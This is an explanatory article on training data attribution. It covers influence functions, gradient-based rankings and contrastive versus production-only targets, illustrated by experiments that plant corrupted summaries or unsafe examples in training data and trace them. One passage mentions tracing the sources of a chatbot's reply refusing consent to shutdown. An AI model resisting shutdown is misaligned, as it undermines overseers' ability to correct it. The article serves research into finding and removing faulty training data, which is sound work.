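# Contrastive and production-only measures of how training data causes model outputs

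## What it means to trace an output to training data

Training data attribution is a family of methods for estimating how much each training example contributed to something the trained model does. Researchers use these methods to trace a model's factual answers to their sources and to find the faulty data behind its errors.

An experiment on news summaries shows the second use. In *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022) planted errors in a set of about 204,000 news articles with short summaries. Where an article and its summary both mentioned England, they changed "England" to "China" in the summary with probability one half, and left the article alone. For example, the altered summary of a report on a football match between England and Norway began "China have reached the quarter-finals of the Women's World Cup". This swap corrupted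 2,383 examples, or 1.168% of the data. They also planted three similar swaps in the same data, such as Scotland for Wales. A summarisation model trained on the altered data wrote "China" in summaries of new articles about England.

Someone who wants to repair this model must decide which of the 204,000 examples to delete. Ladhak and colleagues could check any proposed list against the errors they had planted, but a developer with an ordinary dataset has only the bad summary to start from.

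That bad summary is the *undesired output*, ŷ, which the model produced but should not have. The *reference output*, y, is a better output chosen for comparison. A football match has many acceptable summaries, so Ladhak and colleagues choose the correct text closest to the error, which a person can get by editing the model's sentence. Here y is the same summary with "England" put back.

### Probabilities, losses and gradients

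A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the input x and the tokens already written. The probability of a whole output is the product of these steps:

p(ŷ | x) = p(ŷ₁ | x) × p(ŷ₂ | x, ŷ₁) × p(ŷ₃ | x, ŷ₁, ŷ₂) × …

Products of token probabilities quickly become tiny. Twenty tokens with a probability of one half each give about one in a million. Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is easier to handle. Here the sum is 20 × (−0.69), or about −13.9. Log probabilities are never above zero, and a less negative number means a more probable text. The difference between two log probabilities is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities, so if one output's log probability exceeds another's by 0.69, that output is about twice as probable.

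In training, the *loss* on an example z, written L(z, θ), is minus the log probability that a model with parameters θ gives to the text it should learn to produce. For the summariser, that text is the summary in the training set, even if that summary is wrong. The parameters are the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts.

The *gradient* of a quantity f, written ∇f(θ), lists, for each parameter, the rate at which f changes as that parameter increases. If the parameters shift by small amounts Δ, f changes by roughly ∇f(θ)ᵀΔ, which is the sum of each gradient entry times the shift in its parameter. Training consists of many small steps against the gradient of the loss. Attribution methods use gradients to work out how those steps changed some other quantity, such as the probability of "China have reached the quarter-finals".

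### Leaving examples out

The ideal question is counterfactual: what would the model do if certain examples had been left out of its training set? The literal way to answer it is to delete those examples, train again and compare the two models. Researchers call this *leave-one-out* when they delete a single example. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) describes the simplest version, which trains n models for n examples, each model missing a different example. For the summariser, that means about 204,000 training runs.

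Even a partial check takes a lot of computation. *LoRIF* (2026) reports a leave-one-out test on GPT2-small, a small language model from 2019, for just 50 training examples. The starting parameters and the order of the data vary randomly between training runs, and this noise can hide the effect of removing one example. *LoRIF* therefore repeats the comparison with 50 random seeds. Each seed requires one full model and 50 reduced ones, for a total of 2,550 training runs.

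Leave-one-out has another weakness, which more computing power would not remove. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) points out that when a dataset contains near-copies of an example, deleting one of them probably changes nothing, although together they matter a great deal. The summariser is such a case, because deleting one corrupted summary leaves 2,382 others. Ladhak and colleagues therefore define the task as finding the set of examples whose joint removal makes the retrained model produce the correct output. But 204,000 examples have 2 to the power of 204,000 possible subsets, which is too many to try. In practice, a method gives each example an *attribution score*, which estimates its effect on the trained model, and the developer deletes the highest-scoring examples. This is a compromise because, as Hammoudeh and Lowd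 note, the effect of a group can be much larger than the sum of its members' separate effects.

### The influence function

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought a method from statistics into deep learning that estimates the leave-one-out effect with less computation. The method calculates the effect of a very small change in an example's weight instead of removing the example.

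Suppose that training has found the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over all n examples. Now add a little extra weight ε to one example z, so that the training objective becomes

(1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ).

Setting ε to 1/n would amount to adding a second copy of z, and setting it to −1/n would amount to deleting z. The new objective has its minimum at slightly different parameters, θ(ε). At any minimum the gradient is zero, so the gradient of the average loss plus ε times the gradient of the loss on z must stay at zero as ε changes. Differentiating that condition with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

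H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

This is the shift in the parameters per unit of extra weight. What interests the developer is some measurable consequence of that shift, the *target quantity* f(θ), for instance the log probability of one output. By the chain rule, f changes at the rate

**I = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).**

This is the *influence function*. Its symbols are as follows:

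- I is the attribution score of the training example z for the target quantity f.
- ∇f(θ)ᵀ is the gradient of the target quantity, laid out as a row (the ᵀ) so that it can multiply what follows.
- ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the loss on z. The minus sign in front of the formula is there because training moves parameters against this gradient.
- H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, with one row and one column for each parameter. H⁻¹ is its inverse.

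The Hessian accounts for the rest of the training set, and Koh and Liang describe it as the "resistance" of the other examples. The more sharply a change in the parameters would raise the loss on those examples, the less a single example can move the parameters in that direction.

A model with one parameter illustrates the formula. Let the training data be the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, let the loss on a number z be ½(θ − z)², and let the target quantity be θ itself. The best θ is the mean, 4, and H equals 1. The gradient of the loss on the number 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so its score is 6. Deleting the 10 corresponds to ε = −1/4, which gives a predicted change of −1.5 and a new θ of 2.5. The actual new θ is 2, the mean of 1, 2 and 3. The predicted change is in the right direction but somewhat too small, because deleting a quarter of the data is not a small change. With 204,000 numbers, the discrepancy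 would be negligible.

Papers differ on what the sign of a score means. From here on, **a positive score means that the example raises the target quantity**, so deleting it should lower that quantity by about I/n. For example, when the target quantity is the log probability of a summary, the formula gives a positive score to a training example consisting of the same article and summary. Koh and Liang use the loss on a test example as their target, so a positive score marks a harmful example, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) explains. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) also starts from a loss but drops the minus sign, so its scores match the convention here.

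The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum and that H has an inverse. Large networks usually satisfy neither condition. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) therefore replaces H with G + λI, where G is an approximation to the Hessian that has no negative curvature, λ is a small positive number, and I is the identity matrix (not the score). The resulting scores approximate the effect of readjusting the model while keeping it close to its current parameters and outputs, rather than the effect of training from scratch. How well they predict the effect of a real deletion has to be tested experimentally.

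The method still saves a lot of computation, because the product ∇f(θ)ᵀH⁻¹ does not depend on z and can be calculated once for the whole training set. Each example then needs only its own gradient and one multiplication. Even this takes a lot of computation for a large model's pretraining data. Grosse and colleagues estimated that computing every gradient would cost about as much as the original training, which then ran to millions of dollars. They reduced the cost by sharing each gradient among many queries, or by first narrowing the search to 10,000 candidate texts.

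### TracIn, EK-FAC and BM25

*TracIn*, the method of Garima and colleagues, is one of three tools that recur in the experiments. It does not use the Hessian. For each of several copies of the model saved during training, it takes the dot product of the loss gradient on the training example and the loss gradient on the output under study. It then adds up these products, each weighted by the size of the training step. A positive total means that learning from the example made the output more probable.

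*EK-FAC* (Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature) makes the inverse in the influence function practical to compute. It treats each layer of the network separately, builds the layer's large matrix from two much smaller ones, and then corrects the estimated curvature in each direction. Grosse and colleagues used it to compute influence scores for models of up to 52 billion parameters.

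*BM25* is a search-engine formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, giving more weight to rare words. It uses neither the model nor any gradient, so it is a useful baseline for compute-heavy gradient methods, which should do better than word matching. But according to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), BM25 beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others.

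### Two choices of target quantity

The derivation does not fix the target quantity. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) treats the behaviour to explain and the scoring method as separate choices, and most scoring methods work with many targets. Production-only and contrastive measures differ in the target they use.

A *production-only measure* uses only the probability of one output, or one kind of output. For the summariser, this is f(θ) = log p(ŷ | x). Grosse and colleagues use a measure of this form to look for the training texts that led to a chatbot's reply that it does not consent to being shut down. A *contrastive measure* subtracts the log probability of the reference output from that of the undesired output, giving f(θ) = log p(ŷ | x) − log p(y | x).

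Both measures estimate a counterfactual about the data, and they can use the same formula, Hessian and training gradients. A high production-only score means that the sentence about China would have been less probable without the example, while a high contrastive score means that it would have been less probable relative to the sentence about England. An accurate report of some other quarter-final may well make both sentences more probable, in which case it would score high on the production-only measure but have little effect on the gap between the two sentences.

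"Production-only" is a descriptive name, not an established term. Ladhak and colleagues call it "standard" or "non-contrastive" influence, and Sindlinger and colleagues, who study influence on correct sentences, call their version "correct-only".

### Grading a ranking

When researchers know which examples are corrupt, they can grade a ranking directly. Take ten training examples, two of them corrupt, and suppose that a method ranks the corrupt ones first and fourth. *Precision* is the share of the selected examples that are corrupt. *Recall* is the share of the corrupt examples that the selection contains. Both depend on how far down the list one goes:

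| Examples selected from the top | Corrupt ones among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Some papers report precision at a fixed depth, such as the top ten. The *area under the precision-recall curve* (auPR) summarizes precision across all depths in one number. A common way to compute it is to average the precision at each position where a corrupt example appears, which here gives (1.00 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.75. The *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (auROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen corrupt example ranks above a randomly chosen clean one. The two corrupt and eight clean examples form 2 × 8 = 16 such pairs. The corrupt example in first place outranks all eight clean ones and the one in fourth place outranks six, so the auROC is 14/16,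 or 0.875.

A perfect ranking scores 1 on both auROC and auPR. In a large dataset, a random ranking gets an auROC of about one half and an auPR of about the share of corrupt examples. For the swap of England and China, where 1.168% of the examples were corrupt, Ladhak and colleagues measured an auROC of 49.78% and an auPR of 1.15% for a random ranking. An auPR of 10% would therefore be low in absolute terms but more than eight times the score expected by chance.

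These grades also depend on the list of corrupt examples. A clean-looking article can push the model towards "China" too, and if it isn't on the list, a method that ranks it highly loses precision.

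## Production-only measures: what made this output more likely

For a production-only ranking, a developer needs the trained model, its training set and the undesired output ŷ, but no corrected version of it. For the summary that begins "China have reached the quarter-finals", the procedure has four steps:

1. Compute ∇log p(ŷ | x), the gradient of the log probability of this summary given its article.
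2. Multiply it by the inverse Hessian, or by an approximation such as EK-FAC. Cheaper methods skip this step.
3. For each training example z, compute the gradient of its loss, take the dot product with the result of step 2, and reverse the sign.
4. Sort the examples by score and propose the top ones for removal.

The loss is itself minus a log probability, so the two minus signs cancel. If x_z and y_z are the article and summary in z, the score is

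**∇log p(ŷ | x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇log p(y_z | x_z).**

It is large when the parameter changes that make z's own summary more probable also make ŷ more probable.

### Choosing the target

The simplest target is a single output. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) object that this favours training texts with the same wording, even though the developer usually cares about a behaviour such as flattery or harmful advice. The usual remedy is to add up the log probabilities of many outputs that show the behaviour. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so features the outputs share accumulate and quirks of any one output count for less. Unfortunately, the shared features include the general format of a chatbot's reply as well as the behaviour.

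Kowal and colleagues find a direction in the model's internal activations that tracks a trait such as "evil", and use the activation along that direction, rather than the output, as the target quantity. To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, on four datasets in which half the examples were harmful, for instance bad medical advice. They then removed the top-ranked examples and trained again. On all four datasets, removing the examples ranked highest using their target changed the trait more than removing those ranked highest by ordinary influence functions. A simplified version, which needs no gradients, often worked about as well and scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, against 1,161 seconds for influence functions. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, also calculate influence in activation space, because they consider parameter gradients too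 noisy and too computationally demanding.

Other methods rank training examples by their similarity to ŷ. They may compare words, as BM25 does, or text embeddings, or the model's own hidden states. These scores do not estimate what would happen if an example were missing from the training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a retrieval system of this kind under the label "Similarity not causation".

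The ranking depends heavily on what kind of information a method uses. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven language models and five tasks. Methods that used the same kind of information agreed moderately with one another. Methods that used different kinds, such as gradients, hidden states, embeddings and word overlap, agreed little, and how much they agreed varied with the task. A list of similar texts may still contain the faulty data, but it is a poor substitute for a gradient ranking.

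### Dilution by ordinary tokens

The log probability of ŷ is a sum over its tokens, so its gradient is a sum too:

∇log p(ŷ | x) = ∇log p(ŷ₁ | x) + ∇log p(ŷ₂ | x, ŷ₁) + …

In "China have reached the quarter-finals of the Women's World Cup", only the first word is wrong. The terms for the other words raise the scores of training examples that taught the model to write about quarter-finals, name a tournament or put "the" in the right place. As a result, an accurate report on another match can outrank a corrupted summary about English schools.

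Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, measured this effect in chatbots. They started with 41,573 harmless conversations and mixed in examples from one of two collections. ToxicChat, which comes from real user conversations, supplied 97 unsafe replies and 127 safe replies to unsafe prompts. XSTest-Response supplied 65 and 121, respectively. Unsafe examples made up 0.23% of the training set with ToxicChat (97 of 41,797) and 0.16% of the one with XSTest-Response (65 of 41,759). Pan and colleagues give the share as below 0.025%, which does not match these counts. The counts would fit a bound of 0.25%, so the decimal point may be misplaced.

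The score is the cosine similarity between the target gradient and the training gradient. Using Llama-3-8B's unsafe replies as the target on ToxicChat gave an auPR of 4.7%. That is about twenty times what a random ranking would get, but only 14 of the top 100 examples were unsafe.

To find the cause, they tried single tokens as targets on XSTest-Response. "Commit" gave an auPR of 27.4%, "poison" 17.6% and "weapon" 13.3%, while "the" gave 7.0% and "and" 4.0%. Even "and" did far better than chance, presumably because its gradient also depends on the unsafe words around it. On ToxicChat, they also averaged the gradients of the most useful tokens. Detection improved with the first tokens they added, then declined as they added more. They picked these tokens using the true labels, so the test explains the problem but isn't a method developers could use.

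Their repair keeps the measure production-only and changes the target. First, Llama-Guard-3-8B, a classifier for unsafe text, screens the training set. People then check the flagged examples, of which there were fewer than 200, and the confirmed ones replace the model's replies as the target. For ToxicChat the default was 30 examples. The auPR rose sharply:

| Ranking method | ToxicChat | XSTest-Response |
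|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, target: its own replies | 4.7% | 35.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, target: verified examples | 52.0% | 74.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B, target: its own replies | 4.1% | 11.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B, target: verified examples | 49.1% | 64.1% |
| Wildguard, a safety classifier | 44.5% | 85.9% |
| Random ranking (expected) | 0.23% | 0.16% |

Dilution probably does not fully explain this gain, because the verified examples contain many ordinary words too. They also resemble the examples that the method is supposed to find. According to the paper, they come from the same training set, and its formulas for precision and recall do not exclude them, so part of the improvement may come from finding them again. A revised version, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, treats neutral tokens in the unsafe target texts as a remaining source of noise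 and tries to remove that noise from both the targets and the training examples.

Pan and colleagues then deleted the top 100 examples and trained again. The table gives the share of held-out unsafe prompts that drew an unsafe reply:

| Training data | Llama, ToxicChat | Llama, XSTest | Gemma, ToxicChat | Gemma, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 93.3% | 50% | 90.0% | 100% |
| Without Wildguard's top 100 | 90.0% | 15% | 80.0% | 20% |
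| Without attribution's top 100 | 86.7% | 5% | 66.7% | 15% |
| Harmless conversations only | 66.7% | 0% | 83.3% | 70% |

Removing examples by attribution score worked better than removing them by Wildguard in every column, even on XSTest-Response, where Wildguard was the better detector. Pan and colleagues conclude that attribution picks out the unsafe examples that affect the model most. The test sets are small, though, with 30 prompts for ToxicChat and 20 for XSTest-Response. For Llama on ToxicChat, the improvement from 93.3% to 86.7% is a difference of two prompts. Gemma was safer after training on the filtered data than after training on harmless conversations alone, probably because the filtered data still contained most of the safe replies to unsafe prompts.

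A second experiment by Pan and colleagues supports the dilution account, because its outputs have almost no filler. The model read a short biography and named the person's occupation. They placed 150 biographies of female physicians, relabelled "nurse", among 10,000 ordinary training pairs. They used 50 of the model's biased answers directly as the target and reached an auPR of 47.4% with Llama and 53.0% with Gemma. Ranking by embedding similarity reached 8.9%, which is unsurprising because a mislabelled biography looks just like a correct one.

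They also measured the gap between how often each model recognised male and female physicians. After they removed the top 100 examples by attribution score, the gap fell from 0.16 to 0.14 for Llama and from 0.08 to 0.02 for Gemma. When they instead removed examples by embedding similarity, Llama's gap rose to 0.28.

Shared style causes the same problem as shared words. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones, then repeated the test with safe refusals of unsafe requests in the data. With Llama-3.1-8B, the auPR of hidden-state similarity fell from 98.9% to 58.5%, and that of a gradient method fell from 56.7% to 44.2%. Wildguard's auPR barely changed, from 82.7% to 81.7%. The attribution methods ranked many refusals as unsafe because a refusal deals with the same request in similar language.

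A developer could narrow the target to the one wrong token, "China". That removes the terms for quarter-finals and tournaments. But many clean summaries train the model to begin a match report with a country's name, which makes "China" more probable along with "England" and "Norway".

### Examples with large gradients

A dot product grows with the length of both vectors, so a training example with a very large gradient can score high for almost any output. Such examples are often mislabelled or unusual, and the model's loss on them is high. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020), an early study of the problem, listed the five most influential training images for each of 10,000 test images in a photograph classifier. The 50,000 entries included only 4,869 different images.

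Their correction limits how far a change in one example's weight may move the model. Changing the weight of z by ε shifts the parameters by −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ). If this shift may have a length of at most δ, the largest allowed ε is δ / ‖H⁻¹∇L(z, θ)‖, where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. The target quantity then changes by ε times the influence score I. Since δ is the same for every example, the ranking depends only on

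**I / ‖H⁻¹∇L(z, θ)‖.**

Barshan and colleagues call this *relative influence*. Apart from a constant factor, it is the cosine of the angle between the target gradient and the parameter shift, so it depends on the shift's direction and not its size. Suppose the target gradient is (1, 0). An outlier that shifts the parameters by (5, 20) has a dot product of 5 and a cosine of 0.24. A typical example that shifts them by (2, 0.5) has a dot product of 2 but a cosine of 0.97, so it ranks above the outlier.

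With relative influence, the lists contained more than 26,000 different images. Barshan and colleagues also ran a leave-one-out test on a classifier of handwritten digits. Deleting the top example by ordinary influence changed the test image's loss by 0.0106 on average. Deleting the top example by relative influence changed it by 0.0084, but had less than a tenth of the side effect on the training images' losses.

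Many later methods skip the Hessian and scale each gradient to length one before taking the dot product. Scaling is especially important for language models because gradients add up over tokens, so long passages tend to have large gradients. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched all 365 million passages in an 8-billion-parameter model's training data for the sources of factual answers. Without scaling, long irrelevant passages often ranked highest, and the first ten results included a passage stating the fact for only 1.5% of the prompts, compared with 39.3% with scaling. In the search for unsafe examples by Jiao and colleagues, scaling raised the auPR from 37.1% to 56.7% for Llama-3.1-8B.

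Scaling pushes down mislabelled outliers, which may be the very examples that someone cleaning a dataset should delete. Barshan and colleagues accept that a data scientist may want to see both the scaled and unscaled lists. A scaled score also no longer estimates the effect of deleting an example, because a gradient can point in the right direction but be so small that the example has almost no effect.

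Scaling also does not change the direction of the target gradient. If that direction mostly reflects football vocabulary, texts with football vocabulary still rank first. Pan and colleagues obtained their 4.7% on ToxicChat with a score that already included scaling.

Chang and colleagues had a related problem, because some of their top passages resembled the prompt only in form. Their full method, TrackStar, therefore gives less weight to gradient components shared by all the test prompts. This change and a Hessian approximation together raised the 39.3% to 51.5%. Reducing the weight of shared components would help less with the summariser, because the words that a false summary shares with its correct version are mostly specific to that article.

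### Examples that strengthen general expectations

Some training examples make an output more likely without stating it or containing an error. Chang and colleagues studied them with 5,415 prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". For each prompt they retrieved ten passages with BM25 and ten with TrackStar. An automatic classifier checked whether each passage stated the fact. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on each passage and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed.

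| Method | Prompts with a fact-stating passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Word matching was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages had two and a half times as much effect on the model. The influence test probably favours TrackStar somewhat, because one extra training step is close to what a gradient score predicts. It also measures the effect of adding a passage rather than removing it, because retraining without the passage would have taken too much compute at this scale. Even so, the passages that stated a fact were clearly not always the ones that most affected the model. In a separate search of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, one extra step on a sentence known to state the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for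 TrackStar's choices.

When prompted for the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa. TrackStar's top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor of political science in California. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model may fall back on associations between names and nationalities when it lacks information about the person. Across all prompts, 62% of the retrieved passages contained at least part of the answer's name, and such passages may make that answer more likely in general.

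They also traced the model's wrong answers, which is closer to what a developer investigating an undesired output would do. For 1,592 prompts that the model got wrong, only 7.1% of the retrieved passages stated the model's answer. Many of those answers were defensible, such as "actor" for Ricky Gervais, whom the test listed as a comedian. Far more passages matched only part of a name. When the model gave English as the language of the word "Présent", one of the top passages was a website notice that repeated "only available in English" many times.

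A better estimate would still list such passages, because they did make the answer more probable. But there is nothing wrong with the professor's biography, and deleting it could also weaken correct answers that depend on the same association.

BM25 is an unreliable alternative for finding errors because it depends on shared words. Jiao and colleagues changed names in the training evidence, for example from Microsoft to Google, to break the overlap with the query. BM25 then found 31.3% of the relevant examples in its top 50, while scaled gradients from Llama-3.1-8B found 62.6%.

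### Outputs with no acceptable substitute

A production-only measure is the right choice when the probability of the output itself is the problem. Suppose a chatbot gives out someone's private phone number. Almost any other reply would be acceptable, so there is no particular reference output, and the developer wants the number to become improbable. Comparing the number with a refusal could mislead, because the gap between the two would shrink if refusals became more common, even if the number stayed just as probable.

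The measure's weaknesses also matter less here. The developer can compute the gradient for the digits alone, leaving out the polite sentence around them. General expectations about phone numbers add little to the probability of a specific sequence of digits, so the training examples that raise its probability most are likely to contain it.

The measure also suits questions about correct outputs, such as which documents taught the model a true fact, because there is no error to correct. Toxic text has no single acceptable substitute either, but it is harder to handle because the harm is spread over whole sentences. If a developer uses those sentences as the target, the results again reflect their ordinary words and style as well as the harm.

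## What a contrastive measure computes

A summary that names the wrong country can be corrected by substituting the right one, whereas a leaked phone number has no obvious substitute. Ladhak and colleagues argue for comparing the false summary with the corrected one because making an error less probable does not ensure that the model will produce the correct output. Suppose that deleting some training examples halves the probability of both the false sentence "China have reached the quarter-finals" and the correct sentence "England have reached the quarter-finals". The false sentence is then as probable relative to the correct one as it was before.

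Their definition is a subtraction. Write I(z, ŷ) for the influence of the training example z on log p(ŷ | x), and I(z, y) for its influence on log p(y | x). Then

**contrastive score of z = I(z, ŷ) − I(z, y).**

A positive score means that z moves the model towards the error relative to the correction.

### One gradient difference

The influence function is linear in the gradient of the target quantity, so the two scores merge into one:

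I(z, ŷ) − I(z, y) = −[∇log p(ŷ | x) − ∇log p(y | x)]ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

The bracket is the gradient of log p(ŷ | x) − log p(y | x). This expression is the log odds of the error ŷ against the reference y, so the difference between the two scores is the influence of z on those log odds. The developer computes one gradient for the error and one for the reference, subtracts the second from the first, and continues as for a production-only ranking. For the summariser, this adds one gradient to the roughly 204,000 that the training examples already require.

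If a training example z adds the same amount c to the log probabilities of both outputs, c cancels in the subtraction and the gap does not change. In practice, more of z's effect cancels when the two outputs are more similar. The best case is a *minimal pair*, two outputs that differ only in the property under study, here the name of the country.

Even in a minimal pair, the position of the difference affects the score. If the summaries ended in "a quarter-final place for China" and "a quarter-final place for England", every word before the country would have the same context in both, and its gradients would cancel exactly. In "China have reached the quarter-finals", the wrong word comes first. The model predicts "have reached" after "China" in one text and after "England" in the other, so the gradients for these words are similar but not identical, and their small difference remains in the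 score.

At the country's name, the contrast removes the effects of competing words. A language model computes a number called a *logit* for every token in its vocabulary. It turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum over all tokens. Since "China" and "England" compete for the same position, they share that sum, and it cancels:

log p(China) − log p(England) = logit(China) − logit(England).

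A training example that raises only the logit of "Norway" makes "China" less probable but has no effect on this difference. The difference also corrects for a clean summary that raises both logits by training the model to begin with a country's name, which a production-only target narrowed to the word "China" could not do. Researchers also use logit differences to find the internal components responsible for an output. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which presents one such method, compared the logit difference with two other targets and found that the logit difference generally worked best.

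Contrastive Error Attribution, a method by Ladhak and colleagues, computes scores without gradient products. It trains two copies of the model for a few steps, the first on the corrected summaries and the second on the false ones. The score of a training example is its loss under the first copy minus its loss under the second. Corrupted examples score high because the copy trained on the corrections gives them a lower probability than the other copy does.

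For small steps, this is nearly the same calculation. If each copy takes one step of size η, their parameters differ by η[∇log p(y | x) − ∇log p(ŷ | x)]. Multiplying this difference by ∇L(z, θ) gives η times the contrastive score with the Hessian omitted. The method is also faster because it computes only a loss for each training example, not a gradient.

### Four training examples, ranked both ways

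The invented numbers below show how the two rankings can differ. Each effect is how much including an example in the training set adds to a log probability, so deleting the example subtracts that amount. Real effects would be far smaller for a single example among 204,000.

| Training example | Effect on log p(ŷ), the production-only score | Effect on log p(y) | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|
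| Corrupted summary | +0.30 | −0.10 | +0.40 |
| Clean match report | +0.50 | +0.55 | −0.05 |
| Text about China | +0.10 | 0 | +0.10 |
| Example that only lowers the reference | 0 | −0.20 | +0.20 |

The production-only measure ranks the clean report first, followed by the corrupted summary, the text about China, and the example that only lowers the reference. The contrastive measure ranks the corrupted summary first, followed by the example that only lowers the reference, the text about China, and the clean report.

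Deleting the clean report, the first example on the production-only list, lowers the probability of the false summary by 39%, because e^−0.50 is about 0.61. But it also lowers the probability of the correct summary by 42%, so the odds of the false summary against the correct one rise slightly, by a factor of e^0.05, or about 1.05. Deleting the corrupted summary lowers the probability of the false summary by only 26%, but it raises that of the correct summary by 11%. The odds therefore fall to e^−0.40, or about 0.67, of their original value.

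Suppose the false summary was originally twice as probable as the correct one. If the effects of deleting individual examples add up, as most attribution methods assume (*TRAK*, 2023), deleting the top three examples on the production-only list lowers the odds from 2 to 1.28. Deleting the top three on the contrastive list lowers them to 0.99, which makes the correct summary slightly more probable than the false one.

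The odds compare only two outputs, so odds below one do not guarantee that the model will write the reference. A third output, such as "Scotland have reached the quarter-finals", may be more probable than either. Ladhak and colleagues aim for a retrained model that writes the correct output, which is a stricter criterion than the one their score measures.

### When the contrast changes nothing

Suppose that a model can give only two answers, "yes" and "no", and that "yes" is the error. The two probabilities sum to one, so whatever one gains, the other loses: ∇p(y) = −∇p(ŷ). The gradient of a log probability is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability. Therefore

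∇log p(y) = −∇p(ŷ) / p(y) = −[p(ŷ) / p(y)] ∇log p(ŷ).

Subtracting this from ∇log p(ŷ) gives

∇log p(ŷ) − ∇log p(y) = [1 + p(ŷ) / p(y)] ∇log p(ŷ) = **∇log p(ŷ) / p(y)**.

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, then the probability of "no", p(y), is 0.2, and every training example's contrastive score is five times its production-only score. Both measures therefore rank the examples in the same order. Ladhak and colleagues say this is why earlier work, which mostly studied classifiers, gave little attention to the contrast. They extend the point to classifiers with a few classes, where it holds only roughly because a third class can lose probability to both of the others.

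Comparing the error with "any other output" does not change the order either, because there are again two alternatives whose probabilities sum to one. The target becomes the log odds, log[p / (1 − p)], and its gradient is ∇log p / (1 − p). *TRAK* uses this target to reduce many-class classification to two classes. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* proves the gradient relation for a single token of a language model. The factor 1 / (1 − p) hardly matters for a whole summary, because a text with a probability of one in a million has a 1 − p of almost exactly 1.

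The log odds do make a difference when a method adds them up token by token. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) describes a version of TRAK for language models in which the target is the average log odds of all the tokens in a text. This multiplies the gradient of a token with a probability of 0.99 by 100, but that of a token with a probability of 0.6 by only 2.5. In the false summary, this could give more weight to predictable words such as "World" before "Cup", which are not the words that need explaining.

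The same reweighting can help on the training side. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* tested it with questions that had one-token answers, where the choice of target could not affect the ranking. In one difficult setting, 50 documents stated each invented fact, and the data also contained misleading documents worded like the questions. A plain gradient product recovered 1% of the right documents. Using log odds for the training documents' tokens as well raised this to 35%. The ordinary loss gives almost no gradient to a token that the model already predicts confidently, even if that token states the fact. The improvement came from reweighting training tokens and involved no reference output.

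The contrastive and production-only scores can disagree when the reference is one specific output among many, because the produced output and the reference can both gain probability at the expense of the rest. Suppose a summary begins with "China" with probability 0.30, "England" with probability 0.20, and some other word with probability 0.50. A clean match report in the training data changes these to 0.33, 0.22 and 0.45. The log probability of "China" rises by 0.095, so the production-only score is positive. The odds of "China" against any other word also rise, from 0.43 to 0.49. But the odds of "China" against "England" stay at 1.5, so the contrastive score is zero.

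### Combining several errors

One error may be an accident of wording, so developers usually average over several, which again requires choosing weights. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, used a contrast to find the training sentences that teach a model grammar. Their queries came from BLiMP, a collection of English minimal pairs such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" and the same sentence ending in "herself". They could not use the model's accuracy on these pairs as the target. Accuracy depends only on which sentence is more probable, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined where the two are equally probable.

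They start instead from the margin m, the log probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one. Their target for each pair is −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^−m). The gradient of this target is the gradient of the margin times −σ(−m). For a single pair, this factor only rescales the scores. In an average over hundreds of pairs, it gives more weight to those that the model gets wrong or nearly wrong. The weight is 0.018 for a pair with a margin of 4 and 0.73 for one with a margin of −1.

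The weighting would matter less to someone tracing errors. If the model prefers the false output in every pair, all the margins are negative and all the weights lie between one half and one. The average target is still a single quantity with one gradient, so searching the training set takes no more compute for 400 pairs than for one.

### Choosing the reference

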